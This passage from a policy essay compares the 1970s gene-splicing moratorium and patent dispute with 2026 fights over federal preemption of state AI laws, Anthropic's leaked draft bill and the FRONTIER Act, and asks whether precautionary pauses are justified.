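The companies' argument from competition is weaker than Harvard's was. A state AI law generally covers every large developer doing business in the state, so it does not put one of them at a disadvantage to another. Such a law can still raise everyone's costs, and Schruers says small companies would suffer most.

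By early December 2026 no federal statute overrode state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes President Trump's December 2025 order, which set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

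Pressure from Washington may still have had some effect. In May Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. In Utah, a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. The White House had sent the Senate's majority leader a letter opposing the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

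The two leading developers want national rules, but on different terms. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audits without endorsing the whole bill. Anthropic said in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and critical-incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

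The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong federal law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes a statement defending the draft from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that preemption should be narrow, and that the company would revise the draft to make clearer that states keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. thezvi answered that the proposed federal standard was not strong.

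The FRONTIER Act originally overrode state rules in the same three areas as Anthropic's draft. On 19 November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would override state laws weaker than its own rules but keep more protective ones. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). She may go ahead without him, since Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January.

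Under Trahan's version, developers would still face different rules in different states. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, proposes instead that Congress identify the strongest state protections and match them in national law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company's response to such a law would help show whether it mainly wants uniform rules or lighter ones, a test Harvard never faced.

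A failure in Congress would also leave a larger gap in regulation than it did in the 1970s. The NIH guidelines still bound most university laboratories after the gene-splicing bills failed. AI has no comparable national rules, so preempting state laws without a strong federal standard would remove most of the binding rules that exist.

### Urging restraint while gaining from it

Stanford applied for its gene-splicing patent during the moratorium that both inventors had called for. Anthropic was in a similar position in the autumn of 2026. In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. The draft bill leaked in October, and the company sold $81 billion of shares in November.

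Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that Anthropic's draft bill reads as though business interests had won out over safety. He argues that the bill might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other agency could halt one independently. The danger would have to be imminent and threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

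*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a partial defence from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI alongside harsher views. Bullock considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, but notes that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse broad emergency powers. The Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic makes that a reasonable fear. The same clause would both protect the company's business and guard against abuse, so readers cannot tell from the text alone which purpose mattered more.

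Few scientists knew of Stanford's patent application at the time, but what Anthropic stands to gain is widely known, and any rival that does not want to slow down can cite it. A call for restraint is more credible when the restraint falls most heavily on those calling for it. It fell most heavily on Cohen and Boyer because they were ahead in gene splicing, and Amodei's proposed waiting period would fall most heavily on Anthropic if the company were in the lead. So far, though, Anthropic has accepted a wait of only 14 days.

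### The hazards that did not appear

Gene splicing turned out to be safe, so perhaps the moratorium and strict early rules only delayed useful research, and a pause in AI would repeat the mistake. Berg seems to have been troubled by the question of whether the restrictions were worthwhile. Distillations begins its account of his career by describing his reluctance to say whether he regretted raising the alarm.

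The delay did happen, but the precautions do little to explain why the feared epidemics did not come. There were still no epidemics after the NIH relaxed the precautions, and Grace reports that the weakened bacteria were hardier than biologists had believed. The main lasting benefit was that many researchers learned to handle microbes safely.

A delay that proves unnecessary may still have been a sensible choice. Suppose scientists pause work on 100 unrelated technologies, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that the pause would prevent. About 98 of the pauses will look needless afterwards, but preventing about two disasters may justify all 100. Grace points out that the biologists who urged caution did not necessarily think disaster more likely than not. Scientists still disagree about whether those biologists should have known better in 1975, and Grace found no strong argument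 for safety that they had clearly overlooked.

The reassuring outcome depended on facts about biology, such as that mutant organisms tend to be feeble and that bacteria in nature already exchange DNA with other species. These facts have no bearing on whether people can control advanced AI. The case does show that leading experts can overestimate the dangers of their own field, which is a good reason to decide in advance what evidence would end a pause. Experts can also underestimate danger. In 1939 Joliot's group thought an atomic bomb was many years off, but the United States used two in 1945.

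The outcome also cannot show whether the biologists' precautions would have been enough if the danger had been real. Grace imagines an organism that escapes from laboratories about once a month until new procedures halve the rate. The procedures prevent half the illness if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but they only delay the disaster by about a month if a single escape would devastate civilisation. With a danger that severe, the scientists would have had to stop much of their research indefinitely. Grace could not tell whether they would have done so, given how much they wanted to continue their experiments and avoid outside regulation.
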